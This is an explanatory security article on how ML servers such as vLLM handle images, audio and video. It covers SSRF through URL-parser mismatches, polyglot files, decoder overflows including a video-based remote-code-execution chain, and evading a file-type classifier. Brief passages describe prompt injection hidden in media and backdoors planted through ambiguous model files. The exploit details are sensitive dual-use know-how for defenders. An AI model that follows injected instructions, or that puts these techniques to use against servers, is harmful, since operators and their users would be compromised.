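# Attack surfaces in how machine learning applications read images, audio and video

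## The path from a media file to a model's input

The attack surface of a software system is every point where an attacker can supply input to it or influence it. In machine learning applications that accept images, audio or video, a large part of that surface is in the software that runs before the model. The model in a photo classifier, or in a chatbot that answers questions about pictures, takes arrays of numbers and cannot open a JPEG or an MP4, so ordinary software has to obtain the file, identify its format, decompress it, interpret its other contents and convert the result to a size the model accepts. These steps make up the media pipeline. An attacker who controls the file can target any of them, often without knowing much about the model.

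Many of the documented cases come from vLLM, an open-source program that runs large language models on a server and answers requests over a network. The PyTorch Foundation hosts the project. Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, reports more than 5.6 million installs a month and 1,918 code changes merged in June 2026. Smith, in *Project Update*, counts over 2,000 contributors from more than 50 major companies. Anyone can inspect the code, many people do, and the project asks them to report the flaws they find. A closed commercial service has to perform much the same steps, but outsiders cannot inspect its code or count its bugs. The number of published security advisories for vLLM therefore partly reflects openness and scrutiny, and it is weak evidence that vLLM is less safe than its closed competitors. The flaws are still real, and a project that merges 64 changes a day has many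 chances to add new ones.

### One photo, stage by stage

Suppose someone photographs a receipt with a phone and sends the picture to an assistant that runs on vLLM. The photo measures 4,032 by 3,024 pixels, about 12.2 million in all.

A photo can reach the server in two main ways. The app can put the photo's bytes in the request as a data URL (a web address that contains the file instead of pointing to it), or it can send an ordinary link, and the server downloads the file. The link is riskier because the server makes a network request to an address that a stranger picked. If that address belongs to a machine inside the operator's private network, the attack is a server-side request forgery (SSRF). vLLM's *Security* guide therefore advises operators to list the domains that media may come from, and the server cuts off any download above 256 MB by default. Everything later in the pipeline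 relies on the address leading where the check concluded it would. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* (2026) records that this failed in vLLM when two parsing libraries read the same address differently.

The next step is to check the file's type. The file's name, the media type in the request (such as "image/jpeg") and the file's opening bytes all indicate a format, but they can disagree. vLLM's image loader ignores the media type in a data URL, and the image library Pillow identifies the format from the content. For video, vLLM uses the media type to choose how to decode the data. It splits "video/jpeg" data into separate JPEG images and sends data with any other label to the normal video decoder. The type check relies on the file having one format and on every program that handles it identifying the same one. Polyglot files, which are valid in two or more formats, violate this assumption.

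The server then parses the container, the file format that wraps the encoded picture. vLLM multiplies the width and height given in the header and rejects the image if the product exceeds a limit, by default 178,956,970 pixels. The receipt photo has about 7% of that number. The check has to come before decompression because the size of a compressed file indicates very little about the memory it will need. The photo may take up only a few million bytes on the phone, but at three bytes per pixel it fills about 37 million once decompressed. Code that allocates memory based on the header assumes that the header correctly describes the data that follow it.

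Decoding turns those compressed data into pixels. The decoder has to follow lengths, offsets and tables from the file, so an attacker who supplies the file can choose them. For the rest of the pipeline to work, the decoder must process any file safely and return the whole picture.

A correctly decoded image can still be oriented differently from what the photographer saw. Phones commonly save pixels in the order the sensor delivers them and add an orientation tag, which display software uses to rotate the picture. The tag is part of the EXIF data, a standard block of metadata (data in a file besides the pixels or sound samples) that can also hold the camera model and location. vLLM now applies the rotation itself "so the pixel data matches visual display", according to its code. If the function hits an error, it returns the picture unrotated without reporting the failure, and the next stage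 processes the picture as if it were correctly oriented.

Transparency and colour follow. An ordinary colour JPEG has no transparency, so the receipt passes through unchanged. A screenshot in the PNG format may include an alpha channel, a value for each pixel that gives its opacity. Most models take only red, green and blue, so the software has to lay the picture on a background. For opacity α between 0 and 1, pixel value c and background value b, the result is

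αc + (1 − α)b.

vLLM's *Multimodal Inputs* page gives white (b = 255) as the default background and lets operators choose another. The choice changes the content. A half-transparent black pixel turns mid-grey on white and stays black on black, so the model and a person agree only if the person's viewer happens to use a similar background.

The remaining steps depend on the model. *Image processors*, a guide from Hugging Face, which maintains the widely used Transformers library, describes software that crops or resizes an image and adjusts its pixel values until it resembles the images in the model's training data. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) notes that two well-known image recognition networks, VGG19 and ResNet, take images of 224 by 224 pixels. For the receipt, that means 50,176 pixels instead of 12.2 million, or one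 for every 243. Newer models often accept larger images, but shrinking an image is still a form of sampling, and cropping discards its margins. The later steps depend on the small image showing what the large one shows.

Normalisation shifts and scales the values. A typical formula for each colour channel is

x′ = (x/255 − μ)/σ,

where x is the original value from 0 to 255, and μ and σ are a mean and a standard deviation that come with the model. With both at 0.5, black becomes −1 and full brightness becomes 1. The arithmetic works on any numbers. If one library delivers the channels as blue, green, red and the next expects red, green, blue, the model simply receives wrong colours.

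The result is a tensor, an array of numbers with a fixed shape, here 3 × 224 × 224, or 150,528 values. *The multimodal pipeline*, the documentation of another open-source model server, describes the same sequence of decoding, resizing, normalising and building a tensor. An encoder then converts the tensor into a sequence of vectors, which the server inserts into the user's request where the picture belongs. The pixel tensor does not include the original orientation tag, the transparent layer or the pixels discarded in resizing, so if an earlier step changed the content, the model has no original to compare it with.

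### What changes for audio and video

Audio goes through fewer visible transformations. The decoder produces samples, which are measurements of the sound wave at regular intervals. vLLM initially keeps the file's sample rate. Models such as Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, expect a single channel, so vLLM averages the left and right channels of a stereo recording. Resampling converts the result to the model's rate, 16,000 samples a second for Whisper, and a feature extractor then turns the sound wave into a tensor, as Hugging Face's *Preprocess* tutorial explains. The pipeline is reliable only if the averaged, resampled signal still contains the words a listener would hear in the original.

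An attacker can forge the sample rate in an audio file's header to get past a duration limit. vLLM rejects audio longer than 600 seconds, calculating duration as the number of samples divided by the sample rate. A mono recording of 480 million samples at 48,000 samples per second lasts 10,000 seconds and would be rejected. If the header states a rate a hundred times higher, the calculated duration falls to 100 seconds and the file passes, but the decoded audio still needs 1.92 billion bytes of memory at four bytes per sample. vLLM therefore also limits decoded audio to 256 MiB, regardless of the stated rate.

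A video file usually contains separate streams of pictures and sound. The server unpacks the container, decodes the pictures and chooses which frames to keep. Each chosen frame then follows the image path. In an example on Hugging Face's *Video Processor* page, selecting and resizing frames reduces 100 frames of 1,280 by 1,280 pixels to 10 frames of 384 by 384, which leaves less than 1% of the pixels.

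Rules for choosing frames also differ between models. For a ten-second clip at 30 frames a second, vLLM's sampling code for GLM-4V keeps 20 of the 300 frames, while its code for the later GLM-4.6V keeps about 60. vLLM's general default is 32. The code chooses which frames to keep using the frame count, frame rate and duration recorded in the file, and estimates the duration from the other two if it is missing. This method relies on those numbers being accurate and on the skipped frames resembling the ones kept.

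### How the pipeline fails, and what an attacker gains

An implementation bug is a mistake in the code that lets an input do damage. The two most important forms in media software are memory corruption, where a program writes outside the memory it reserved, and exhaustion, where a small file uses up memory or processing time. Such bugs are common in the libraries that machine learning software depends on. *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports dozens of them. They are often noticeable because the process crashes, hangs or uses more and more memory.

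An interpretation conflict occurs when two programs, or a program and a person, read different content from the same input. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaw types, lists this as CWE-436. The receipt photo is a simple example. An earlier version of vLLM's loader opened the image and converted its colours without applying the orientation tag, so a picture that stood upright on the phone could reach the model sideways. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3406* lists the missing step as part of the root cause of CVE-2026-12491 (a CVE number is the public identifier of a known flaw). An interpretation conflict need not cause a crash. A server with this flaw returns a normal answer to a normal request, so an operator who watches only for crashes will not notice it.

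Adversarial examples exploit what the model has learned, not flaws in the pipeline. The attacker computes small changes to an image that make the model misjudge a picture people still recognise. The pipeline works correctly, and every program produces the same pixels. Image-scaling attacks, which hide one picture inside another so that it appears when the image is shrunk, also cause wrong answers. But Quiring and colleagues point out that these attacks do not depend on the model and would succeed even against networks that resisted adversarial examples. A better-trained model can still give the attacker's answer because it interprets the substituted picture correctly, so the fix belongs in the pipeline. *Summoning Demons* (Stevens, Hong and colleagues, 2017) similarly distinguishes flawed implementations from the limits of learning algorithms in its table of the attack surface of machine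 learning programs.

An attacker can use the same kind of pipeline failure for different goals. The most powerful goal is to run code on the server, usually by corrupting memory in a decoder. Stopping the service takes less skill, since a crash or an oversized allocation is enough. To change the model's answer, an attacker may substitute a different picture or deliver a prompt injection, which hides instructions in the input data that the model follows as if its user had given them. An interpretation conflict suits prompt injection well because the person who checks the file never sees the instructions. Memory corruption can also change the answer if it lets the attacker overwrite the result of a classification.

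An attacker may also want to read data. SSRF can expose internal services, and a photo's metadata can reveal where its owner lives. Caches can also leak data, though less obviously. vLLM lets callers label a media file with their own identifier so the server doesn't have to process it again. On a shared server, an attacker who reuses another customer's identifier receives output derived from that customer's file. By default, vLLM computes the identifier from the file's content, which prevents this.

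The last goal is poisoning, in which the attacker plants altered examples in the training data so that the model learns something false or learns to react to a secret trigger. People who review training data usually look at it in an ordinary image viewer. Xiao and colleagues observed that machine learning frameworks and desktop viewers could parse the same image differently, so reviewers can miss poisoned data.

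The table gives the assumption that the rest of the pipeline makes at each stage, and the consequence when it is false.

| Stage | Assumption | What breaks if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Upload or fetch | The address leads to a permitted host, and the reply is of tolerable size | The server contacts internal machines or runs out of memory |
| Type check | The file has one format, and all programs agree on it | A scanner checks one format and the decoder opens another |
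| Container parsing | The header matches the data | Code reserves too little memory, or far too much |
| Decoding | The decoder handles malformed data safely | The service crashes or runs the attacker's code |
| Orientation | The pixels stand as a person sees them | The model receives a turned or mirrored picture |
| Transparency and colour | The viewer and the pipeline use similar backgrounds and colours | Hidden content appears, or visible content vanishes |
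| Resizing or cropping | The small picture shows what the large one shows | The model receives different content |
| Normalisation | Value range and channel order match the training data | Answers get worse without an error message |
| Tensor | The array has the shape the model expects | The request fails or the server crashes |
| Audio mixing and resampling | The header's rate is true, and the words survive conversion | Memory runs out, or the model receives different speech |
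| Video frame choice | Reported timing is true, and the chosen frames represent the clip | Whole scenes never reach the model |

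## Fetching a file and checking its type

### When the server follows a link

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is dangerous because a server can usually reach machines that its users cannot. In an example from Mozilla's MDN page *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, an image service opens an administration page that only programs on the same machine can reach and relays the contents to the attacker. An address that begins with "file:" may make the service read its own disk.

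A model server normally returns only the model's reply and not the downloaded file, but an attacker can still learn about the internal network. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, explains that response times and error messages are enough to map internal machines and services. Some requests also cause damage directly. In llm-d, a system that runs vLLM across many machines, a forged request could report false memory use to an internal service and trigger wrong scaling decisions or even a shutdown.

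CVE-2025-6242 is the earliest of four SSRF flaws in vLLM. From version 0.5.0 until 0.11.0, vLLM fetched media from any web address. OSV rates the flaw 7.1 on CVSS, the standard severity scale from 0 to 10. Version 0.11.0 added a list of permitted domains. Corgea's *vLLM*, a security company's copy of a later advisory, includes the code for this check. The code compares the address with the list only if the operator has set one, so a server upgraded to 0.11.0 with no other changes still fetches media from any address.

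Operators who did set a list soon had another problem, because programs interpret a backslash in a web address differently. An address can contain a user name before the host, separated from it by an at sign. Given `first.example\@second.example`, a program that treats everything before the at sign as a user name will take second.example as the host, while one that ends the host at the backslash will take first.example as the host and the rest as a path. OSV attributes the difference to two specifications, RFC 3986 and the WHATWG standard that browsers follow.

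In CVE-2026-24779, vLLM checked the host with Python's urlparse function but made the request with a library that uses a different parser, urllib3. An attacker could write a URL from which urlparse extracted a permitted host and urllib3 extracted an internal one. The fix moved the check to urllib3's parser. But vLLM also has an asynchronous download function, which can wait for many downloads at once and makes its requests through aiohttp, which uses the yarl parser. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3411* (2026) describes the resulting flaw, CVE-2026-25960, in which vLLM approved the host that urllib3 extracted and aiohttp contacted a different one. The table shows what happens to the example address.

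| vLLM code | Download function | Host the check reads | Host the server contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | Ordinary | second.example (urlparse) | first.example (urllib3) |
| Before the repair | Asynchronous | second.example (urlparse) | second.example (yarl) |
| After the repair | Ordinary | first.example (urllib3) | first.example (urllib3) |
| After the repair | Asynchronous | first.example (urllib3) | second.example (yarl) |

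For this address, the repair moved the mismatch from one function to the other.

The advisories give different versions for the repair. *CVE-2026-24779* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gives 0.14.1, as does OSV's entry for the same flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-25960* gives 0.15.1, and OSV lists only 0.15.1 and 0.16.0 as affected by the asynchronous mismatch. If 0.14.1 already contained the new check, then 0.14.1 and 0.15.0 probably have the asynchronous flaw too, and a scanner that relies on OSV's list will miss it. An operator can avoid this uncertainty by requiring at least version 0.17.0, which fixed the mismatch.

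Parsing the address once and making the request from the result is safer than replacing one parser with another, because a mismatch can return when somebody adds a third parser. vLLM's repaired synchronous function comes close to this. It gives the download library the address as the checking parser rewrote it, with the backslash encoded as part of the path, so any later parser finds the same host. In the asynchronous flaw, according to OSV, aiohttp received the user's original text.

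Even a perfect check doesn't protect a route that skips it. vLLM can also process a file of queued jobs, and the function that downloads audio for those jobs did not check the list of permitted domains. Corgea lists this flaw as CVE-2026-34753 and rates it 5.4, the same score OSV gives the asynchronous mismatch.

An address can also pass a correct check and then lead somewhere else. Include Security's *Mitigating SSRF in 2023* (2023) describes two ways an attacker can do this. The attacker's website can redirect the server to an internal address, and the server follows the redirect without checking again. In DNS rebinding, the attacker controls the record that translates a domain name into a numeric address, and changes it between the check and the request. A list of permitted domains makes rebinding difficult, because the attacker would need to control a permitted domain's records, but a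 redirect from a permitted site can still succeed. vLLM therefore advises operators to consider switching redirects off. The list protects the internal network but doesn't make the downloaded files trustworthy. vLLM's sample list, for example, includes github.com and Wikimedia's upload server, where members of the public can publish files.

Include Security once published libraries that check the IP address immediately before connecting. They close the gap between the check and the connection, but developers have to remember to use them, and they don't affect separate programs that the application starts, such as media converters. The company now prefers to send all outgoing requests through a single proxy that applies the rules, and to block all other outgoing traffic with a firewall. This seems the better choice for a media pipeline, since it would also have covered vLLM's queued jobs,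 but running and maintaining the proxy is significant extra work for a small team.

Attackers already use image loaders this way. OSV's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that LMDeploy, another open-source model server, fetched image addresses without checking them until version 0.12.3. The security company Sysdig ran a vulnerable copy as a decoy, and Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports the first attack 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared on GitHub's main advisory page. The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes, some of which used the image field to try to obtain cloud credentials and to look for databases on the local machine. Nobody had published exploit code, but the advisory identified the vulnerable file and parameter. The project's own page had already carried the advisory for about three and a half days, so the delay is longer if counted from there. A decoy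 also can't show how many real servers lost data. Sysdig's main recommendation is to configure Amazon's credential service to require a session token, which the image loader can't obtain because it can send only simple download requests.

### Five ways to identify a file

Once a file arrives, the server has to determine its type from its name, the type the sender declared, the bytes themselves, or some combination.

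| Method | What a match proves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| File extension | Somebody gave the file this name | Anyone can rename a file |
| Declared media type | The sender or hosting server attached this label | The label may have nothing to do with the bytes |
| Signature bytes | A format's marker is where the checker looked | The rest of the file can be damaged or belong to another format |
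| Full parsing | This parser accepts the file as this format | Another parser may read it differently, and a hostile file can exploit bugs in the parser |
| Learned classifier | The sampled bytes resemble training files of this type | Small deliberate changes, or content outside the sample, can mislead it |

Applications usually check a file's type by its signature, such as the eight fixed bytes at the start of a PNG or the two-byte marker at the start of a JPEG. The Unix program `file` and its engine, libmagic, apply thousands of such rules. Google's Magika replaces the rules with a small neural network. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version that takes 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file, estimates a probability for each of 113 types, and uses a generic label when its confidence is too low. On 1.2 million test files, it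 reached an average F1 score of 99%, while the best older tool reached 88% on the types it supported. (F1 combines how often a label is right with what share of the files of that type the tool finds.) Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) expanded coverage to more than 200 types, and the project page, Google's *Magika*, still reports average precision and recall of about 99% on Google's own test set.

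Very little of that gain comes from images, because `file` already scored 100% on JPEG, PNG and BMP. The test set also favoured signatures. To make sure of their labels, Fratantonio and colleagues checked that each binary file contained the opening bytes its extension called for, and they left out files from the scanning service VirusTotal that any antivirus engine had flagged. The scores therefore describe ordinary files. Magika is much more useful for scripts, which have no fixed opening bytes. It scored 99% on PowerShell code, while `file` scored 1%.

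Gmail uses Magika to help decide which specialised malware scanner should examine an attachment. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) misled Magika 90% of the time by changing 13 bytes of a malware sample. They could calculate which bytes to change because Gmail was using the same model that Google had published. They then developed a defended version that depends partly on keeping some details secret, and Gmail has deployed it. A well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded against this version 20% of the time. That is a large improvement, but the success rate is still too high for Magika to be the only check.

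*How to better identify (weaponized) file formats* (Lagadec, 2025) describes a way to evade Magika that needs no calculation. The newer model takes its input from the first and last 1,024 bytes of a file, which leaves out almost all of a long video. Lagadec added a few kilobytes of blank space before and after more than 1,000 malicious scripts, and Magika labelled every one as plain text. The 2024 paper describes stripping blank space before sampling, but the padding still worked, so the released tool probably strips only a limited amount.

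Lagadec recommends checking the extension and the content together because desktop systems use the extension to choose which program opens a file. That argument is good for email attachments but weaker for a media pipeline, where Pillow ignores the file's name. A type check is useful to the extent that it predicts how the next program will handle the file, and in a pipeline the operator can specify that directly.

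### Files with two formats

A polyglot file has more than one correct type, so the question "what type is this?" has no single answer. According to *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024), such a file can behave completely differently in different programs. Lagadec demonstrated a short text file that opened in a text editor, a web browser or a PDF viewer depending on its extension.

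The best-documented case in imaging involves DICOM, the format in which hospital scanners save pictures. A DICOM file starts with 128 bytes that software can ignore, followed by the letters "DICM". The standard leaves those bytes free so that a file can also carry the header of another format. In 2019 Markel Picado Ortiz, a researcher at the security company Cylera, used them for the header of a Windows program. That header needs only 64 bytes and includes a pointer to the rest of the program, which can sit further inside the file in a data field that medical viewers skip. The resulting file was a valid scan that Windows could also run. The flaw has the identifier CVE-2019-11687.

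Opening such a file in a viewer shows the scan and doesn't start the program, so the attacker needs another way to run it. The file is dangerous because different tools identify it differently. A tool that checks for a signature at the very beginning identifies a Windows program, while a medical imaging model's loader, which looks 128 bytes in, identifies a scan. If the security team has set its antivirus software to skip medical images, the program can move through the archive with them. Deleting the file may also destroy a patient's record.

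Filling the 128 bytes with zeros on arrival is an obvious defence that leaves the scan intact, but some DICOM files are polyglots for good reasons. In 2019, David Clunie, a longtime editor of the standard, proposed storing microscope slides in files that are both DICOM and TIFF, so that ordinary pathology software could open them. A hospital that uses such files would have to allow a TIFF header and reject everything else.

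A tool that returns one label is poorly suited to polyglots. Fratantonio and colleagues acknowledge that Magika has this limitation and suggest looking at its top few labels, but they did not measure how well that works. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* considers detectors that can return every format a file satisfies, which suits polyglots better.

### When the decoder makes its own choice

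Even a file with one valid format can contain something the operator did not expect. MP4 is a container, and the video inside it may use any of several codecs (methods of compressing pictures or sound). The media type "video/mp4" does not identify the codec unless the sender adds an optional parameter, which may be false. Media libraries such as FFmpeg read the codec's identifier from the container and start the matching decoder. An operator may accept only MP4 files, believing they contain H.264, the most common codec, and still expose dozens of old decoders that no legitimate user needs. A flaw in JPEG 2000 decoding exposed vLLM to attack through video files in this way.

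ImageTragick, a group of flaws that researchers disclosed in May 2016, made the same problem famous for still images. ImageMagick, a program that many websites used to resize uploads, built text commands to run other programs for some tasks. It did not properly filter the text it took from the file, so an attacker could add commands (CVE-2016-3714). The dangerous instructions belonged to drawing formats that few websites meant to accept. But ImageMagick identified files by their content, so a drawing named "photo.jpg" passed an extension check, and ImageMagick then opened it as a drawing. The researchers advised websites to verify the signature bytes before calling ImageMagick and to disable the risky formats in its configuration.

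FFmpeg had a related weakness in the same year. Online video often uses a playlist, a text file that lists the addresses of short video segments. FFmpeg recognised playlists by their content and fetched the addresses in them. An attacker could upload a playlist named as a video file and use it to make FFmpeg read a local file and send part of it to an outside server in a web address (CVE-2016-1897). An application that never accepts links can therefore still have an SSRF problem, because an uploaded file can contain them. Checking the address in the user's request will miss these links, but a proxy or firewall that covers the decoder's process can catch them.

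### Recognising a file before using it

The URL mismatches, the polyglots and the mislabelled drawings all involve programs that decide separately what an input means. Language-theoretic security, an approach that Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and colleagues developed in the early 2010s, offers a general remedy. It treats an input format as a formal language and each valid file as a sentence in it. One component of a program, the recogniser, should confirm that the entire input belongs to the language before any other code acts on the data. Many media programs instead read a header, allocate memory and decode a little, and detect a contradiction only after they have acted on the earlier fields.

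The approach also has a mathematical argument for simple formats. An algorithm can determine whether two definitions of regular languages, the kind that basic search patterns describe, accept exactly the same inputs, but no algorithm can do this for every pair of context-free grammars, which allow arbitrarily deep nesting. The more expressive a format is, the harder it is to prove that two parsers agree. Testing can reveal a disagreement, as it did with the backslash, but passing many tests does not prove that none remains.

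Suha Hussain, then a security engineer at Trail of Bits, applied these ideas to machine learning in a 2024 talk, *Incubated ML Exploits*. She looked for input-handling bugs in tools that save and load trained models, built polyglot and ambiguous model files, and used them to plant backdoors (hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers). Her examples concern model files, so they are only indirect evidence about images and audio, but they show that the problem is practical in machine learning, where tools written by different teams often parse the same file.

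The practical objection to full recognition is that media formats are too loose. Lagadec explains that PDF viewers, for instance, generally accept up to a kilobyte of stray data before the header, even though the specification does not provide for it. He shows a malicious PDF that exploits this tolerance; libmagic labelled it as unknown data and Magika as a certificate. Some phones save a "motion photo" by attaching a short video after the end of a JPEG, so a server that rejects all trailing data will also reject legitimate photos. To confirm that a compressed picture is valid to the last pixel, the recogniser has to decompress it, and decompression is the step that operators most want to protect.

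*WAFFLED* (2025) studied web application firewalls, which filter requests but sometimes parse them differently from the application they protect. It proposes a normaliser that enforces the official standards and could in theory prevent every bypass in the study without significantly reducing usability. The paper acknowledges that real deployments face compatibility limits and customers with special needs. The result is somewhat encouraging, but it may not carry over fully to video files, which are much more complex than web requests.

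For media, a reasonable compromise is to accept only a small, strictly checked part of each format. A service that reads receipts doesn't need every kind of TIFF or old video codecs, so it can accept ordinary JPEG and PNG files and refuse everything else, including some valid files. This lacks the guarantee of a complete recogniser, but it keeps a large amount of code out of an attacker's reach. The operator can also count the refused files and widen the list of accepted ones if customers complain.

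### An order for the checks

The order matters because each check should finish before riskier code runs.

1. Write down the formats, codecs and network protocols that the application needs, and refuse everything else. Removing unused decoders when building the software is stronger than disabling them in a setting that someone can forget.
2. Read the signature bytes at the position the format requires, and choose one permitted format. If the declared type or extension disagrees, reject the file or at least record the conflict.
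3. Name that format when calling the decoder. Pillow's function for opening images accepts a list of permitted formats, and without one it will try every format it supports. FFmpeg can restrict formats, codecs and protocols separately.
4. For audio and video, inspect the streams inside the container and reject unexpected codecs. Set FFmpeg's codec restriction before this inspection, because FFmpeg may decode a few frames just to learn a stream's properties.
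5. Find where the format ends and reject any data beyond that point. If customers send motion photos, cut off the attached video and pass on only the picture. Re-encoding the picture into a canonical form removes such leftovers as well.

The decoder in step 3 must receive the same bytes that the earlier steps examined. If the application checks a download and then gives the original link to a media library, the library downloads the file again, and the attacker's server can send a different one.

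## Decoding: code execution and memory exhaustion

Checks on a file's address and format determine which decoder opens it, but an attacker can still choose almost every byte that the decoder reads. A compressed picture or recording is largely a set of instructions for rebuilding the original, including its dimensions, the number of colour channels, and the position and length of each block of data. A decoder reserves memory according to some of these numbers and fills it according to others. If the numbers are inconsistent and the code doesn't check them against each other, the decoder can write past the end of the reserved memory.

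Most widely used media decoders are written in C or C++, which are fast but do not automatically check that a write stays inside its buffer (a reserved block of memory). Python raises an error when a program writes beyond the end of a list, whereas a C program usually continues and overwrites whatever lies next to the buffer. Many buffers are on the heap, the area from which a program takes memory as it runs. The neighbouring data may include the address of a function that the program will call later, and an attacker who replaces that address can make the program run different code. Overwriting data that is less useful to the attacker usually crashes the program. Writing the application in Python doesn't prevent this, because Pillow and OpenCV, a computer vision library that many machine learning programs use to read images and video, leave most of the decoding to compiled C and C++ code.

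Two recent flaws in libheif, an open-source library, show how simple the mistake can be. The library decodes HEIF, the format in which recent iPhones save photos, and the related AVIF format. Intruder's *CVE-2026-32741* (2026) describes a function that sized its buffer from the picture's declared dimensions, then copied as many bytes as a different field in the file specified. An attacker could overflow the buffer just by making the second number larger. Version 1.22.0 fixed this but introduced another overflow, which Intruder's *CVE-2026-84383* (2026) rates 9.8 out of 10. A crafted file could contain two transparency layers with different precision. The code reserved one byte per value, as the first layer required, and then wrote two-byte values from the second. Each layer's fields could be correct, so checking them one at a time would not have found the problem. Version 1.23.2 fixes this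 second overflow.

Offsets can also make a decoder read outside a buffer. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-4YJK1P9J · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* reports that FFmpeg, while opening one type of video file, allocated a 1 MiB buffer and then read a four-byte value starting 16 bytes past its end. The position apparently came from the file. Such a read can crash the program or expose data from elsewhere in its memory, but it doesn't give an attacker control.

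### A bitmap that opened a remote shell

Xiao and colleagues demonstrated this danger in machine learning frameworks (collections of code for building and running neural networks) in 2017. They counted the outside packages used by TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch. TensorFlow imported 97 Python modules, Torch imported 48 Lua modules, and Caffe linked to 137 libraries. The counts are only roughly comparable because the team measured Caffe with a different tool. Even so, Caffe had the most dependencies and by far the least code of its own, about 127,000 lines against TensorFlow's 887,000. Its image-decoding code was in those dependencies, so a reviewer who read only Caffe's own code would have missed it.

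The flaws were in those dependencies. Of the 15 that received CVE numbers, 11 were in OpenCV and three were in other media code: a module that reads sound files and the image libraries Jasper and OpenEXR. The last was in NumPy, a library for numerical arrays. One of its functions never finished when given an empty array, so a crafted sound file could hang a TensorFlow program that classified city noises. The paper lists 12 of the 15 flaws only as crashes or denial of service.

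The most serious result came from a BMP image. A BMP file can include a palette, a numbered list of colours, so that each pixel needs to store only a number from the list. OpenCV reserved 1,024 bytes for the palette, enough for 256 colours at four bytes each, but read as many colours as the file's header specified. If the header specified more than 256, OpenCV wrote past the end of the reserved space. With a crafted image, the team obtained a remote shell, a command line on the attacked machine, from an image classification program that comes with Caffe.

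Xiao and colleagues also describe two ways memory corruption could change a classification. The attacker could overwrite the result after the model had computed it, or take over the program's control flow and make it skip parts of the model or run them in a different order. They identified an OpenCV flaw that would in principle allow the first, but they don't report an experiment in which a label changed. The missing experiment matters little in practice, because an attacker with a shell has easier ways to change a program's answers. OpenCV fixed that flaw by rejecting images whose width, height or total pixel count exceeded fixed limits. These limits also help against files that exhaust memory.

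*On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed a much larger set of 3,049 vulnerabilities in five projects, using data up to January 2023. TensorFlow had 2,154 of them, OpenCV 563, PyTorch 217, Caffe 70 and Keras 45. Only 443 came from official CVE records. The team found the rest by searching the projects' code changes for terms such as "crash" and "overflow" and reviewing the matches by hand. The most common of seven root causes was poor control of memory and other resources, with 950 cases, including a flaw in TensorFlow's PNG decoding. Incorrect calculations caused another 418, including an integer overflow in OpenCV's image loading, where a number grows too large for the space that holds it and wraps round to a small one.

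The study confirms that the kinds of mistake Xiao and colleagues found remained common. Its total of 3,049 covers flaws in entire frameworks, including a division by zero in a Keras layer that concerns the mathematics of training, so it is not a count of ways to attack a media pipeline. TensorFlow was the only one of the five projects that kept its own security advisories, which may partly explain why it had the most flaws in the count. The total also leaves out most flaws in separate libraries such as FFmpeg, because the team searched the five projects' own code and records. The earlier list of 15 is more useful for a reviewer of media software because it names the library that contained each flaw.

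### A video link that could take over a model server

In February 2026 vLLM published an advisory for CVE-2026-22778, a vulnerability that let an attacker run commands on a server by sending it a link to a crafted video. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), a copy of the advisory, rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. The attack combined two flaws in different libraries, and each would have been much less serious alone.

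The first flaw weakened address space layout randomisation (ASLR), a standard defence against memory corruption. Under ASLR, the operating system places a program's memory at unpredictable addresses each time it starts, so an attacker who can overwrite a function's address doesn't know what to replace it with. When Pillow could not identify an image, its error message included the memory address of the object that held the file, and vLLM returned the whole message to the sender. An attacker could therefore send a broken image and receive a heap address in reply.

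According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, this reduced the number of guesses from 4 billion to about 8. At one guess a second, that cuts the time from about 127 years to about 8 seconds. Every wrong guess would probably crash the server and attract attention.

The second flaw was the overflow itself. People see fine detail mainly through differences in brightness, so video formats commonly store brightness at full resolution and each of two colour channels at half the width and half the height. A colour channel then needs only a quarter of the memory. JPEG 2000, an image format that can also serve as a video codec, has a channel-definition field that assigns the stored channels to their roles. The decoder followed this field without checking that each channel would fit its new buffer. A file could therefore direct the full-size brightness channel into a quarter-size colour buffer. At one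 byte per value, a frame of width W and height H overruns the buffer by

WH − (W/2)(H/2) = 0.75WH

bytes. In the example in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), a frame of 150 by 64 pixels puts 9,600 bytes into a buffer of 2,400, which is 7,200 too many. The attacker chooses the dimensions and so controls how much neighbouring memory the decoder overwrites.

vLLM contained neither the decoder nor any direct reference to JPEG 2000. It passed the downloaded video to OpenCV, whose package included a copy of FFmpeg 5.1, and FFmpeg started the decoder that the container named. An allow-list of codecs would have stopped the file at that point.

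The attack worked only on servers running a model that accepted video, on vLLM versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1. A default installation required no login. GitLab adds that an API key did not prevent the attack, because one route processed the request before checking the key. A list of permitted domains would have blocked links to the attacker's own site, but probably not every attack, because vLLM also accepts video data inside the request.

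Version 0.14.1 removes the addresses from error messages and uses a fixed version of OpenCV. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* suggested that operators who could not update immediately disable video models. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778*, which covers Red Hat's own AI server products, gives no workaround that meets the company's standards for ease of use and stability. Disabling video is an easy decision for a chatbot that rarely receives any, but it would shut down a video analysis service.

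### Why scanners miss bundled libraries

The decoder flaw had been public for almost five months when vLLM's advisory appeared. Google had reported it in FFmpeg as CVE-2025-9951. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025), published on 9 September 2025, lists only FFmpeg versions below 8.0 as affected. Red Hat later confirmed that the attack on vLLM depends on this flaw.

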